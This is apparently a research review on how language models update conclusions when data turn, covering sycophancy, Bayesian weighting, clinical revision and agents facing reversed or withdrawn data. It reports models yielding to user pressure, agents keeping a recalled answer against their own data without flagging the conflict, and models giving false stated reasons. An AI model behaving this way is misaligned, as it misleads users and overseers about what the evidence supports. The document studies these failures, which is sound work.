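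Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to Claude Code leaving out rules for what would count as support. Judging by their counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. With the neutral prompt, 11 runs planned such a rule and none declared support. With the instruction to select, eight runs planned one and at least six of them declared support. Writing down a rule therefore gave little protection, perhaps because the agent could choose a looser one. The agent was also obeying a bad instruction more than being sycophantic, since the user openly told it what to do.

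Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, wrote four summaries of results, paired each with four requests, and collected 30 replies per pair. A second model judged whether each reply had reached the wrong conclusion.

| Data | Neutral request | Asked for honesty | Asked to find support | Asked to find flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
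| Large study, no effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Small study, unclear | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

With the neutral request, the model misread the data only once in 120 replies. The summaries included p-values and robustness checks, which probably helped.

The small study is the closest match to an interim result. When the user asked the model to find support, all 30 replies were wrong, but mostly not in the direction the user wanted. Most declined to claim an effect but called the study credible evidence of *no* effect, which 24 observations could not show. A hopeful request can evidently distort a conclusion without making the model agree with the user. Across all 480 replies, the judge found only five that presented a result too favourably.

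The judge's labels need some caution because they can contradict each other. The judge could also mark a reply as wrong "only in tone", which by definition requires the right conclusion, yet it gave both labels to at least 97% of replies in the two worst cells. Each type of data was a single fixed summary, so the details of that summary may have influenced the result.

These experiments mostly fix the question and the data in advance, whereas a working researcher makes many small choices with a model's help. One bioinformatics researcher describes a less obvious form of sycophancy in this kind of work, in which models favour tests likely to give good-looking results and interpret the output to suit the framing the user seems to want. This is one person's account, without a comparison in which only the user's hopes changed, so the behaviour could also come from following the data or from a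 general bias towards positive results.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A model that changes its answer after a user replies may be giving in to pressure or responding to new evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates these with a two-turn test. The model first answers a question on its own. It then receives either a reply in which the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" without giving evidence, or a reference note that supports the right answer.

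They define two rates:

$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers that became wrong after pressure}}{\text{all answers that were right at first}}$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that became right after evidence}}{\text{all answers that were wrong at first}}$$

The test covered four small open models and four sets of questions, on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic reasoning. These are the averages across the four sets.

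| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated on a reference note | Updated on the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models used the note less when it began with "I think", which presented it as the user's own claim. Sycophancy alone would have made them use it more. But "I think" also signals doubt, so it is reasonable to give the note somewhat less weight.

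Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure, by showing them pairs of replies and rewarding the preferred one. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The four failures were all on Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training. In nine of those 12 combinations, at least one of the two updating rates also fell. In four of the nine, neither rate fell by more than about five points, but in the other five, at least one fell by more than 15. For Llama 3.1 on fact-checking, yielding fell by 33 points and updating on the reference note fell by 54.

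Training on both goals together worked better, but still left a conflict in seven of the 16 combinations. This may be because yielding and updating involve many of the same neurons. On the questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating.

The updating rate is of limited use for studying reversed results because every note supported the right answer. A model that believed any note at all would score perfectly. The test separates sycophancy from responsiveness to evidence, but it cannot separate rational updating from following whatever data the model is given.

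### Why making a model firmer is not enough

A remedy that only makes a model less likely to change its answer could lead a model that used to give two opposite explanations to keep the first one even after the data reverses. This would look like an improvement in a test where users push back but never offer evidence.

The same problem appears in much stronger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added a claim about the answer to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. The claim was false for the half of the questions that the model had answered correctly and true for the rest. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted a claim from a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

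Opus 5 looks far better when judged only on sycophancy. Yet both models were only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a claim from the trustworthy source as from the user, so by this ratio Opus 5 resisted both more but was no better at distinguishing between them. A model that is sure of its answer may have good reason to resist even a textbook, which could explain part of the difference between the two models. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, with and without prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. These prompts made the models less willing to accept claims from both the user and trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

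Their other results weaken the idea that sycophancy is mainly an attempt to win approval. Models followed the user's false claim about as often when told only a private grader would see the answer. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Sycophancy and data-following may therefore both come from giving too much weight to whatever has just appeared in the conversation. The user still had some special influence, because an unsupported claim swayed models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

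The harm from sycophancy also depends on how a model handles evidence generally. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' changes of belief with Bayes' rule and reports that sycophancy significantly increased most models' errors when they already tended to update too much. A model that updates too little could end up closer to the right answer if a user pushes it in the right direction.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective remedy. A model first quotes the parts of a prompt that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. The method then makes the model attend less to the pressure and more to the information while it answers. In the hardest condition, where the model's original answer, the user's claim and the supplied information all differed, the method cut the rate of following the user from 22.5% to 5.5%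 and raised the rate of following the information from 44.0% to 58.2%.

This shows that a model can resist users without ignoring everything else. But He and colleagues deliberately made the conflicting information false, and they scored accepting it as a success. That scoring is suitable for testing whether a model uses the information it receives, but it would also reward data-following. An analyst reading an interim count needs to give the numbers the weight they deserve, which may be less than the model already gives them.

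### When an added sentence is evidence

The wording of a question can change a model's estimate even when the evidence stays the same. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a venture or plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100. By this measure, a model leans towards optimism if the total is higher and towards pessimism if it is lower. GPT-5.4's totals were on average 10 points above 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 7.7 points below.

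The researchers then added either a favourable or an unfavourable sentence to the scenarios for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. The favourable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. GPT-5.4 remained optimistic and Claude Sonnet remained pessimistic in both cases.

Cho and Koshiyama describe this as susceptibility to narrative, but their example sentences contain evidence that could reasonably change an estimate: one gives a founder ten years of industry experience, and the other gives the founder no prior startup experience. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate made before learning about the founder should equal the average of the estimates made afterwards, weighted by how common each kind of founder is, so the possible changes must balance. If the two sentences described the only two kinds, a rise of 13 and a fall of 7 would balance if 35%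 of founders were experienced, and a rise of 15 and a fall of 10 if 40% were. Those shares are plausible, so the shifts are not clearly irrational.

The calculation is rough because a founder could have ten years in an industry and still be new to startups. The shifts might also be too large, but we can't check this because the scenarios are invented and have no known outcomes.

A sentence counts as evidence for a conclusion if it would be more likely to appear when the conclusion is true. "Visitors in interviews found the short form easier" is evidence for page B by this test, while "the whole team is excited about the short form" mostly is not. A fair experiment would include both kinds of sentence and compare their effects.

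Cho and Koshiyama think sycophancy is an unlikely source of the models' general lean, because estimates changed by less than two points when the scenario concerned "you" or "your friend" instead of "a person". But none of those versions includes what the user hopes to hear, so the check is weak evidence of how a model would answer page B's designer.

### Hiding the user's side from the model

If a model cannot disregard information about the user, another option is to query a copy that was never given it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates with different standards of cleaning. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so the test directly varied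 the user's stance while holding the facts fixed.

Labelling a party as the user raised the log-odds that the model would side with that party by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A shift of 9.3 is enough to raise the chance of siding with someone from 1% to 99%. When told not to be sycophantic, Qwen stayed strongly biased and GPT-4.1 overcorrected, favouring the other party.

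Self-blinding works as follows:

1. Replace "my side" and "their side" with arbitrary names, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".
2. Send the edited prompt to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the conversation.
3. Return the copy's verdict to the original model.
4. Let the original model give the final answer.

The models rarely started this process themselves in the disputes, and often left out necessary information when they did, so the researchers prepared the edited prompts. Both models then accepted the copy's verdict in most cases, and their bias towards the user became much smaller, though some remained. Qwen accepted 94% of verdicts that favoured the user and 89% of those that did not. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83% and 76%.

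Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy. The gap could also arise if the original model combined the copy's verdict with its own view, which already leaned towards the user. Either way, using the copy's verdict as the final answer would remove the labels' remaining influence.

To investigate the mixed case in the sign-up test, we could give the copy the counts without mentioning that the user designed page B. If the original model's answer confidently favors B and the copy's does not, the user's hopes probably made the difference. If the copy's answer also claims that short forms take less effort, the early numbers were enough to produce that explanation.

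## How models revise as evidence accumulates and turns

Even a copy of a model that has no information about the user can revise a belief too much or too little in response to new numbers. Models usually revise in the right direction, but the right amount is harder to get because it depends on how much evidence already supports the belief, and the belief's current value doesn't show that.

### Two coins with similar records

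One coin has landed heads 6 times in 10 tosses and another 600 times in 1,000, so an ideal observer puts the chance of heads near 0.6 for both. If each coin then lands heads only twice in ten more tosses, the estimate should fall to 0.41 for the first coin but barely move for the second, because the second estimate was based on a hundred times as many tosses.

The same reasoning applies to the sign-up test. Among the first 2,500 visitors to each page, B led by 0.8 percentage points, and among the next 7,500, A led by about 0.67. The later group is three times as large, so A leads overall by (3 × 0.67 − 0.8) / 4, or about 0.3 points. An analyst who gives the early visitors too little weight will overestimate A's lead, and one who gives them too much may still favour B.

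### What 64 tosses are worth to a model

Li and colleagues measured this weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the models evidence about a coin in one of two forms, either a record that listed every toss or a summary that stated only the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two forms as identical. The researchers then added the same new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and fitted this equation to the models' new estimates:

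$$\text{estimate} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new tosses, and *m* is the number of new tosses. The slope *a* measures how much of the old belief is kept, and *S* measures how much the new tosses influence the updated belief. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the weight *w* is 16 × 4 = 64, the number of old tosses.

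The models' weights were often far from 64 and depended on the wording of the question. One question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows results for five of the larger models.

| Model | Next hundred: record | Next hundred: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
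| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Sixteen new tosses should count for 20% of an estimate when there are 64 old ones. If the old tosses are weighted as though there were only 20, the new ones count for 44%, and if they are weighted as though there were 151, the new ones count for about 10%. The same model can therefore follow new data too quickly when it reads a list and too slowly when it reads the totals, as Qwen3-32B did on the first question. Larger models came no closer to the correct weight of 64 than smaller ones.

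The form of the new evidence also mattered. In several models, sixteen new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when given as a count as when written out. People who keep a model informed about a running experiment usually paste in new totals, which could move its estimate more than the raw log would.

Li and colleagues propose that each time a model answers, it estimates the rate again from whatever text it attends to, rather than keeping a tally of the evidence behind a belief. It recovers the proportion of heads better than the number of tosses. When they blocked later parts of Llama 3.1 8B's input from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses, the belief's weight fell to 29% of its previous value, close to the 25% of the record that remained visible.

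If this account is right, writing the counts down should help, and it did. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw the summary or the record. A model that miscounted answered from its wrong total. Among the leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the record.

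Current models can therefore weigh evidence well when they need only two counts, but coin flips are the easiest case. An analyst with a half-finished experiment also has to judge whether the later visitors resemble the earlier ones, which can't be determined from a single total.

### Patients who get better or worse

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how models revise their estimates when the evidence is messier. They used the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours after admission, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next day.

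The controlled part of the study used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 4,545 real transitions from one time point to the next. Each test kept the patient's history and the model's previous assessment fixed and inserted new breathing measurements that were either worse or better, at three strengths. The last column shows how much more strongly the model responded to worsening than to improvement, after adjusting for how far each estimate could move.

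| Strength of the new evidence | Change after worsening | Change after improvement | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.43 points | −11.66 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.86 points | −18.72 points | +0.061 |
| Strong | +45.21 points | −25.55 points | +0.158 |

The model revised its estimates in the right direction in at least 97% of the worsening cases and in 87% to 92% of the improving ones, and it nearly always revised them further when the evidence was stronger. Adding neutral text had no effect, and repeating information the model already had left 97% of its estimates unchanged.

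Zeng and Zhang still call the updating unreliable, partly because worsening evidence moved the model more than improving evidence did. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. To adjust for this, they divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. Worsening evidence then still had more effect when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle.

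That adjustment does not quite match Bayes' rule. Starting from 30%, evidence that multiplies the odds by four should move the estimate 47% of the way to 100%, while evidence that divides the odds by four should move it 68% of the way to 0%. A rational model that starts below 50% should therefore show a larger adjusted response to improvement. Qwen3-8B's adjusted response to strong evidence favoured worsening most (0.324) in the patients with the lowest previous estimates, for whom Bayes' rule predicts a larger response to improvement. The imbalance for those patients is probably greater than the adjusted figure suggests.

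All this assumes that the two kinds of evidence were equally strong, which nobody established. A drop in a patient's oxygen level may be stronger evidence of danger than an equal rise is of safety. Zeng and Zhang did not calculate how far each change should have moved the estimate, so their experiment shows an imbalance but not whether the model overreacted to bad news, underreacted to good news, or did neither.

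### The pull of an earlier estimate

Zeng and Zhang's second reason is stronger. They kept the current measurements fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points. In the same test on a second outcome, the use of drugs to support blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

An earlier assessment can be useful if it draws on information that is no longer available. But here the description of the patient's current state summarised the previous 24 hours, which at these time points covered the whole stay. An earlier estimate from the same records should have added almost nothing, and a model that relies on it counts the early measurements twice. A model that has already explained an interim result would make the same mistake if it treated its first interpretation as evidence alongside the full data,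 which already include the early visitors.

The researchers also report that this tendency reduces accuracy. When they gave Qwen3-8B its own real earlier assessments, 46% of its later estimates became less accurate and 30% improved. Average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points in all eight models tested this way.

These figures show less about revision than they appear to. Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation poorly even without seeing any earlier assessments. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Seeing the earlier assessments also raised its estimates by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the time points came within a day of ventilation, so a general rise in the estimates would have worsened more of them than it improved, whatever its cause.

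Telling the model to consider the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong, weakened the pull of that assessment by less than 1.5 points. Neither instruction reduced the average error, and the warning increased it slightly. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule outside the model that kept the earlier assessment's influence only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. Among estimates whose accuracy still changed, the share that got worse fell from 60% to 47%. But the rule kept that influence in only 5.6% of cases, so in practice it mostly meant asking the model without the earlier assessment.

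### Measuring a change of belief in decibans

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing changes of belief. Moving from 50% to 60% takes exactly as much evidence as moving from 90% to about 93%, because both changes multiply the odds by 1.5. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, therefore measure changes in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced:

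$$\text{change in decibans} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, three roughly double them, and one raises them by about a quarter. Igoe and colleagues call the quantity measured in decibans the "weight of evidence". It is how far a new result moves a belief, unlike the evidence weight in the coin experiments, which is how much data the belief is already based on.

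Decibans are convenient because successive changes can be added. In the sign-up test, the interim data move an ideal analyst 3 decibans towards "B is better by half a point" and away from "there is no difference". The data from later visitors move the analyst back about 15 decibans, for a total of about −12.

Igoe and colleagues applied the measure to real biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment they withheld from the model, and they chose the hypotheses so that half were true.

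They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, along with Ibis0, three versions of the Qwen model that they had trained to give accurate probabilities. The third version, the classifier, outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text. Each time they added a result, they sent the whole list of results in a new prompt. The prompt didn't include the models' earlier estimates, so unlike the model in the hospital study, they had no previous answers to justify.

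On average, every model raised its belief in the hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. To judge the size of these changes, the researchers grouped them and checked how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after a large increase than after almost no change. If the changes are the right size, a change of 5 decibans in the model's belief goes with a change of 5 decibans in the actual odds, a slope of 1. All the slopes were below 1, so the models overreacted. Qwen without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large, while the best Ibis0 version had a slope of 0.89. The two commercial models fell in between.

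Random variation in the models' replies makes the overreaction look larger than it is. A model asked twice about the same evidence may answer 40% and then 45%, and the method counts the difference as a reaction to evidence. But the classifier gives the same answer every time, and its slope was still only 0.41, so random variation cannot explain all of the overreaction.

A model can overreact to single results and still end up close to where it started. After all sixteen results, Claude Opus 5's forecasts had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the truth, the least of any model. Forecasts from Qwen without reasoning had moved the furthest, 4.4 decibans, but were the least accurate.

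### Order, and results that point in opposite directions

To test for order effects, Igoe and colleagues placed one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or last among nine uninformative ones. The first column of figures shows how much higher the model's belief was when that result came first than when it came later. A positive figure means that the model gave more weight to early evidence, and a negative one means the opposite.

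| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Inconsistency on opposite results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order of the evidence hardly affected the commercial models. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to late evidence, which would move a belief of 50% by less than two percentage points. Even the classifier's extra weight on early evidence would move it by only about six. If a model like these keeps its first interpretation of an experiment despite later evidence, the position of the early numbers in a list is probably not the main reason.

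The last column comes from a test with equal and opposite evidence. The researchers took a clear supporting result and made an opposing version by reversing the direction of the effect. They showed the model each result alone and then both together, and measured how much the change in belief from seeing both differed from the sum of the two separate changes. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 1.55 decibans, enough to move a belief from 50% to 59%. For Qwen without reasoning, the difference would move a belief from 50% to 85%.

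This test checks whether a model's changes are consistent with each other, which is a weaker requirement than treating opposite results evenly. A model that moves up 6 decibans for the supporting result, down 2 for the matching opposing result and up 4 for the pair would score a perfect zero, even though it gives the supporting result three times as much weight. A careful reader also should not always add the two changes exactly, because two flatly contradictory measurements suggest that the measuring method is unreliable.

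The classifier made the most accurate forecasts of any model but was among the least consistent on both tests. Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed this inconsistency.

### When the support for an answer disappears

Evidence can also turn when part of it has to be discarded. For example, the company might discover that the interviews in which visitors praised the short form never took place. That would remove one reason to favour page B but leave the sign-up counts unchanged, so the right response is to check what the remaining evidence supports.

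Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a simple task. A model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model chose correctly, the researchers withdrew the statement that gave that candidate priority and asked again. In half the cases, the same candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, and in the other half it should have changed.

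Ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, chose correctly almost every time at first. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should have changed but in only 46.7% of those where it should have stayed the same. Five models kept the right answer less than 30% of the time, and two of those almost never did. The other five kept it at least 61% of the time, with Qwen3-32B at 98%. The weaker models behaved as if withdrawing the candidate's priority had ruled the candidate out.

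When the models wrote a brief reason before answering, accuracy rose to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. However, the reasons could be false. In one example, candidates U, X and S had scores of 701, 774 and 837 respectively, and S lost its priority but should still have won. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B both chose X and wrote that it had "the highest score at 774". In the companion case, where X did have the highest score, both models gave the same reason in almost the same words, with 837 in place of 774.

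This resembles post-hoc rationalisation, because the models gave a reason that would justify changing their answer, whether or not it was true. Park and colleagues favour a more innocent explanation for some replies, in which the model may have taken the withdrawal to mean that S was no longer a candidate. X did have the highest score among those left, so the false statement would follow from that misunderstanding. It is impossible to tell from the replies which happened. They are also hand-picked examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the stated reasons were false.

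Instructing models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points across this task and three others on logic and story facts, in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Training on examples of the same task raised it by 31 to 53 points, but training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the others by only 2 to 6 points. The models may have learned each task's patterns more than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence.

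Most of the errors in this experiment came from a willingness to drop answers, which a reader might mistake for open-mindedness. A test of revision therefore needs cases where the model should keep its answer as well as cases where it should drop it.

### Reasons that followed a price up and then down

None of these experiments shows a model explaining data before and after they turn. The nearest observed case is an older one, from del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*. In early 2024, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take part in a laboratory market designed for people. Six copies of a model forecast the price of a good over 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. In each round, they gave their reasoning before their number. In one version of the market, the forecasts themselves drove the price:

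$$\text{price} = \frac{20}{21}\,(\text{average forecast} + 3) + \text{noise}$$

If every agent forecasts 60, the price stays at about 60. If they all forecast 80, the price is about 79, so a high forecast nearly comes true when every agent shares it. The GPT-4 agents soon settled near a steady price, while the GPT-3.5 agents produced a bubble.

In round 36, with the price climbing, one agent cited the "upward trend" and expected it to continue. Growth stopped in round 39, when another agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros. In its written reason, that agent still cited a continuing upward trend and predicted a further rise, so the lower number was probably due to randomness in the model's output, which the researchers had set high. The price then fell slightly, and by round 42 one agent was predicting "a further decline" because of the recent decrease, while another still expected a rebound.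 Eventually all six agents lowered their forecasts as the price fell, and it kept falling until the end.

The sequence resembles that of the sign-up test. Chance helped reverse the trend, and the agents then followed the data, taking the new direction as a reason to expect it to continue.

This is a mild version of the failure, though. The quoted reasons for the rise and the fall come from different agents, so they do not show one agent contradicting itself. Both forecasts also follow from a single rule, that trends continue, whereas no single rule makes a short form both the reason that B wins and the reason that it loses. Following the trend was also a sensible way to earn money in a market where the other agents did the same.

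Nobody asked the agents why the price had turned, and they also had little chance to notice that their reasons had changed. They could see every past price but only their own last three rounds of reasoning, so by round 42 an agent could no longer see what it had written in round 36.

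## When models keep the old answer after the data reverse

The agents in the simulated market gave new reasons soon after the price turned. A model that explains whatever numbers it is given would always do this, but models also fail in the opposite way, by repeating an answer learned in training when the data support a different one. In the sign-up test, a model failing this way might still recommend page B after A had clearly won, because its training data included many claims that shorter forms get more sign-ups.

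Most studies of this failure present the reversed data in a new session. They therefore test whether data can override a model's prior beliefs, but not whether the model will defend an explanation it has just given.

### One question with four versions of its data

Zhang and Li took their single-cell questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark based on published studies. The data files list how active each gene is in each cell. One question is which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels, and the official answer is PECAM1.

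For each question, the researchers first chose a reference statistic that determines which answer the data support. Here it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the highest value wins. They then prepared four versions of the data:

1. In the original version, PECAM1 has the highest value.
2. In the intact version, the cells and genes are in a different order and the cells have new names, but PECAM1 still has the highest value.
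3. In the withdrawn version, PECAM1 is missing from the file, so nobody can calculate its value.
4. In the reversed version, PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, have swapped values in every cell, so PAX7 has the highest value.

The researchers checked every edit with the statistic. They also removed traces of the edits, because one agent had discovered a swap during development from a file name left inside a compressed file.

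They ran six agents on this question, for a total of 16 runs on each version.

| Runs | Original and intact | Withdrawn | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reported that the data could not support an answer | PAX7 |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the withdrawn version and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

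Zhang and Li combine the three tests into one score, evidence-grounded accuracy:

$$\mathrm{EGA} = P\big[\,a(E)=c^\star \;\wedge\; \big(a(E_{w}) \neq a(E) \,\vee\, \text{flag}\big) \;\wedge\; a(E_{r}) = c'\,\big]$$

Here *a* is the agent's answer, *E* is the original data, and *c*\* is the official answer. The agent must get the original question right. On the withdrawn data, *E*<sub>w</sub>, it must change its answer or flag that the data do not support an answer. On the reversed data, *E*<sub>r</sub>, it must choose *c*′, the answer those data support. All 16 runs were right on the original PECAM1 data, but only Haiku's three runs also met the other two conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is 3/16, or 19%.

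This question is a weak test because it is about which gene "was used" in the tendon, and editing a file does not change what the original scientists did. An agent that recognised PECAM1 as the standard marker could keep that answer and be right about the published study.

### How often agents followed the reversed data

Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided with a single statistic. The researchers dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18. They ran three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex, three times each on every version. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 once in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research.

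| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the reversal | Kept the original answer after the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 15% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 31% | 35% |
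| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 28% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy when given the data and 83% when given only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. They followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Chance variation does not explain this, because two runs on unedited data gave the same answer 98% of the time.

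In most of the runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict with the data. But agents also rated how well the data supported their answer, and they claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of those where they followed the reversal. A user who checked this rating would have known that something was wrong, but usually not what the problem was.

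The 61% is more informative than the 41% about what models do after a reversal. Evidence-grounded accuracy also requires an agent to react when data are withdrawn, and keeping the same answer in that case can be reasonable. For example, an agent that finds three of the four genes inactive in endothelial cells can infer that the fourth is the answer. An agent also gets credit for switching to a wrong answer when a gene disappears, which accounts for part of Haiku's lead. When Zhang and Li counted only explicit statements that the data could not support an answer, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%.

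Haiku's lead over Sonnet in following reversals is also uncertain. With only 18 questions, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 52% to 91% for Haiku and from 30% to 74% for Sonnet.

### Adding "the data are insufficient" as an option

The multiple-choice format forced agents to choose an answer even when the evidence was gone. In 35% of the Claude runs on the withdrawn data, the agent reported that the data were insufficient to decide the question, but it still gave the official answer in 84% of those runs.

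Zhang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with an extra option, which was to answer that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, where their accuracy stayed about the same. They chose it in 57% of the runs on withdrawn data, and their score for the official answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and had given the official answer as "a low-confidence extrapolation". With the extra option, it declined to answer. Letting models call a number series random had a similar effect.

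The option did little for reversed data, which is unsurprising because those data do support an answer. Agents chose it in 6% of those runs, and the share keeping the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%. With withdrawn data, agents still answered questions about marker genes by elimination, even when they had the option.

### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it cannot analyse them properly or because its prior knowledge overrides the analysis. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the data and the text with a meaningless code, such as G21386. They kept the measurements and the edits the same.

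| Claude agents, ten questions | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| Kept the original answer after the reversal | 36% | 4% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without the data, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, so the codes had prevented most recall. With the data, the agents still answered nearly as well as before. So they could do the analysis, and they nearly always accepted its result once they no longer recognised the genes. The two GPT models showed the same change, rising from 53% each to 93% and 87%.

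This is strong evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Zhang and Li point out that the codes remove other cues along with the knowledge. For example, an agent can only suspect an error in the file if it knows which gene it is looking at. A familiar name, unlike a code, may also make a question such as "which gene was used" sound like a request to recall a study.

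Another of their comparisons weakly supports the explanation from prior knowledge, but only if one question is left out. If knowing the answer is the obstacle, the Claude agents should follow more reversals in runs where they had not answered correctly without data. They followed 57% in those runs and 62% in the runs where they had answered correctly. But about 9 of the 28 runs behind the 57% come from a single question, on which no Claude agent followed the reversal and a second way of analysing the data was defensible. Leaving that question out raises the 57% to about 84%. The support is weak because most of the remaining runs come from just two questions.

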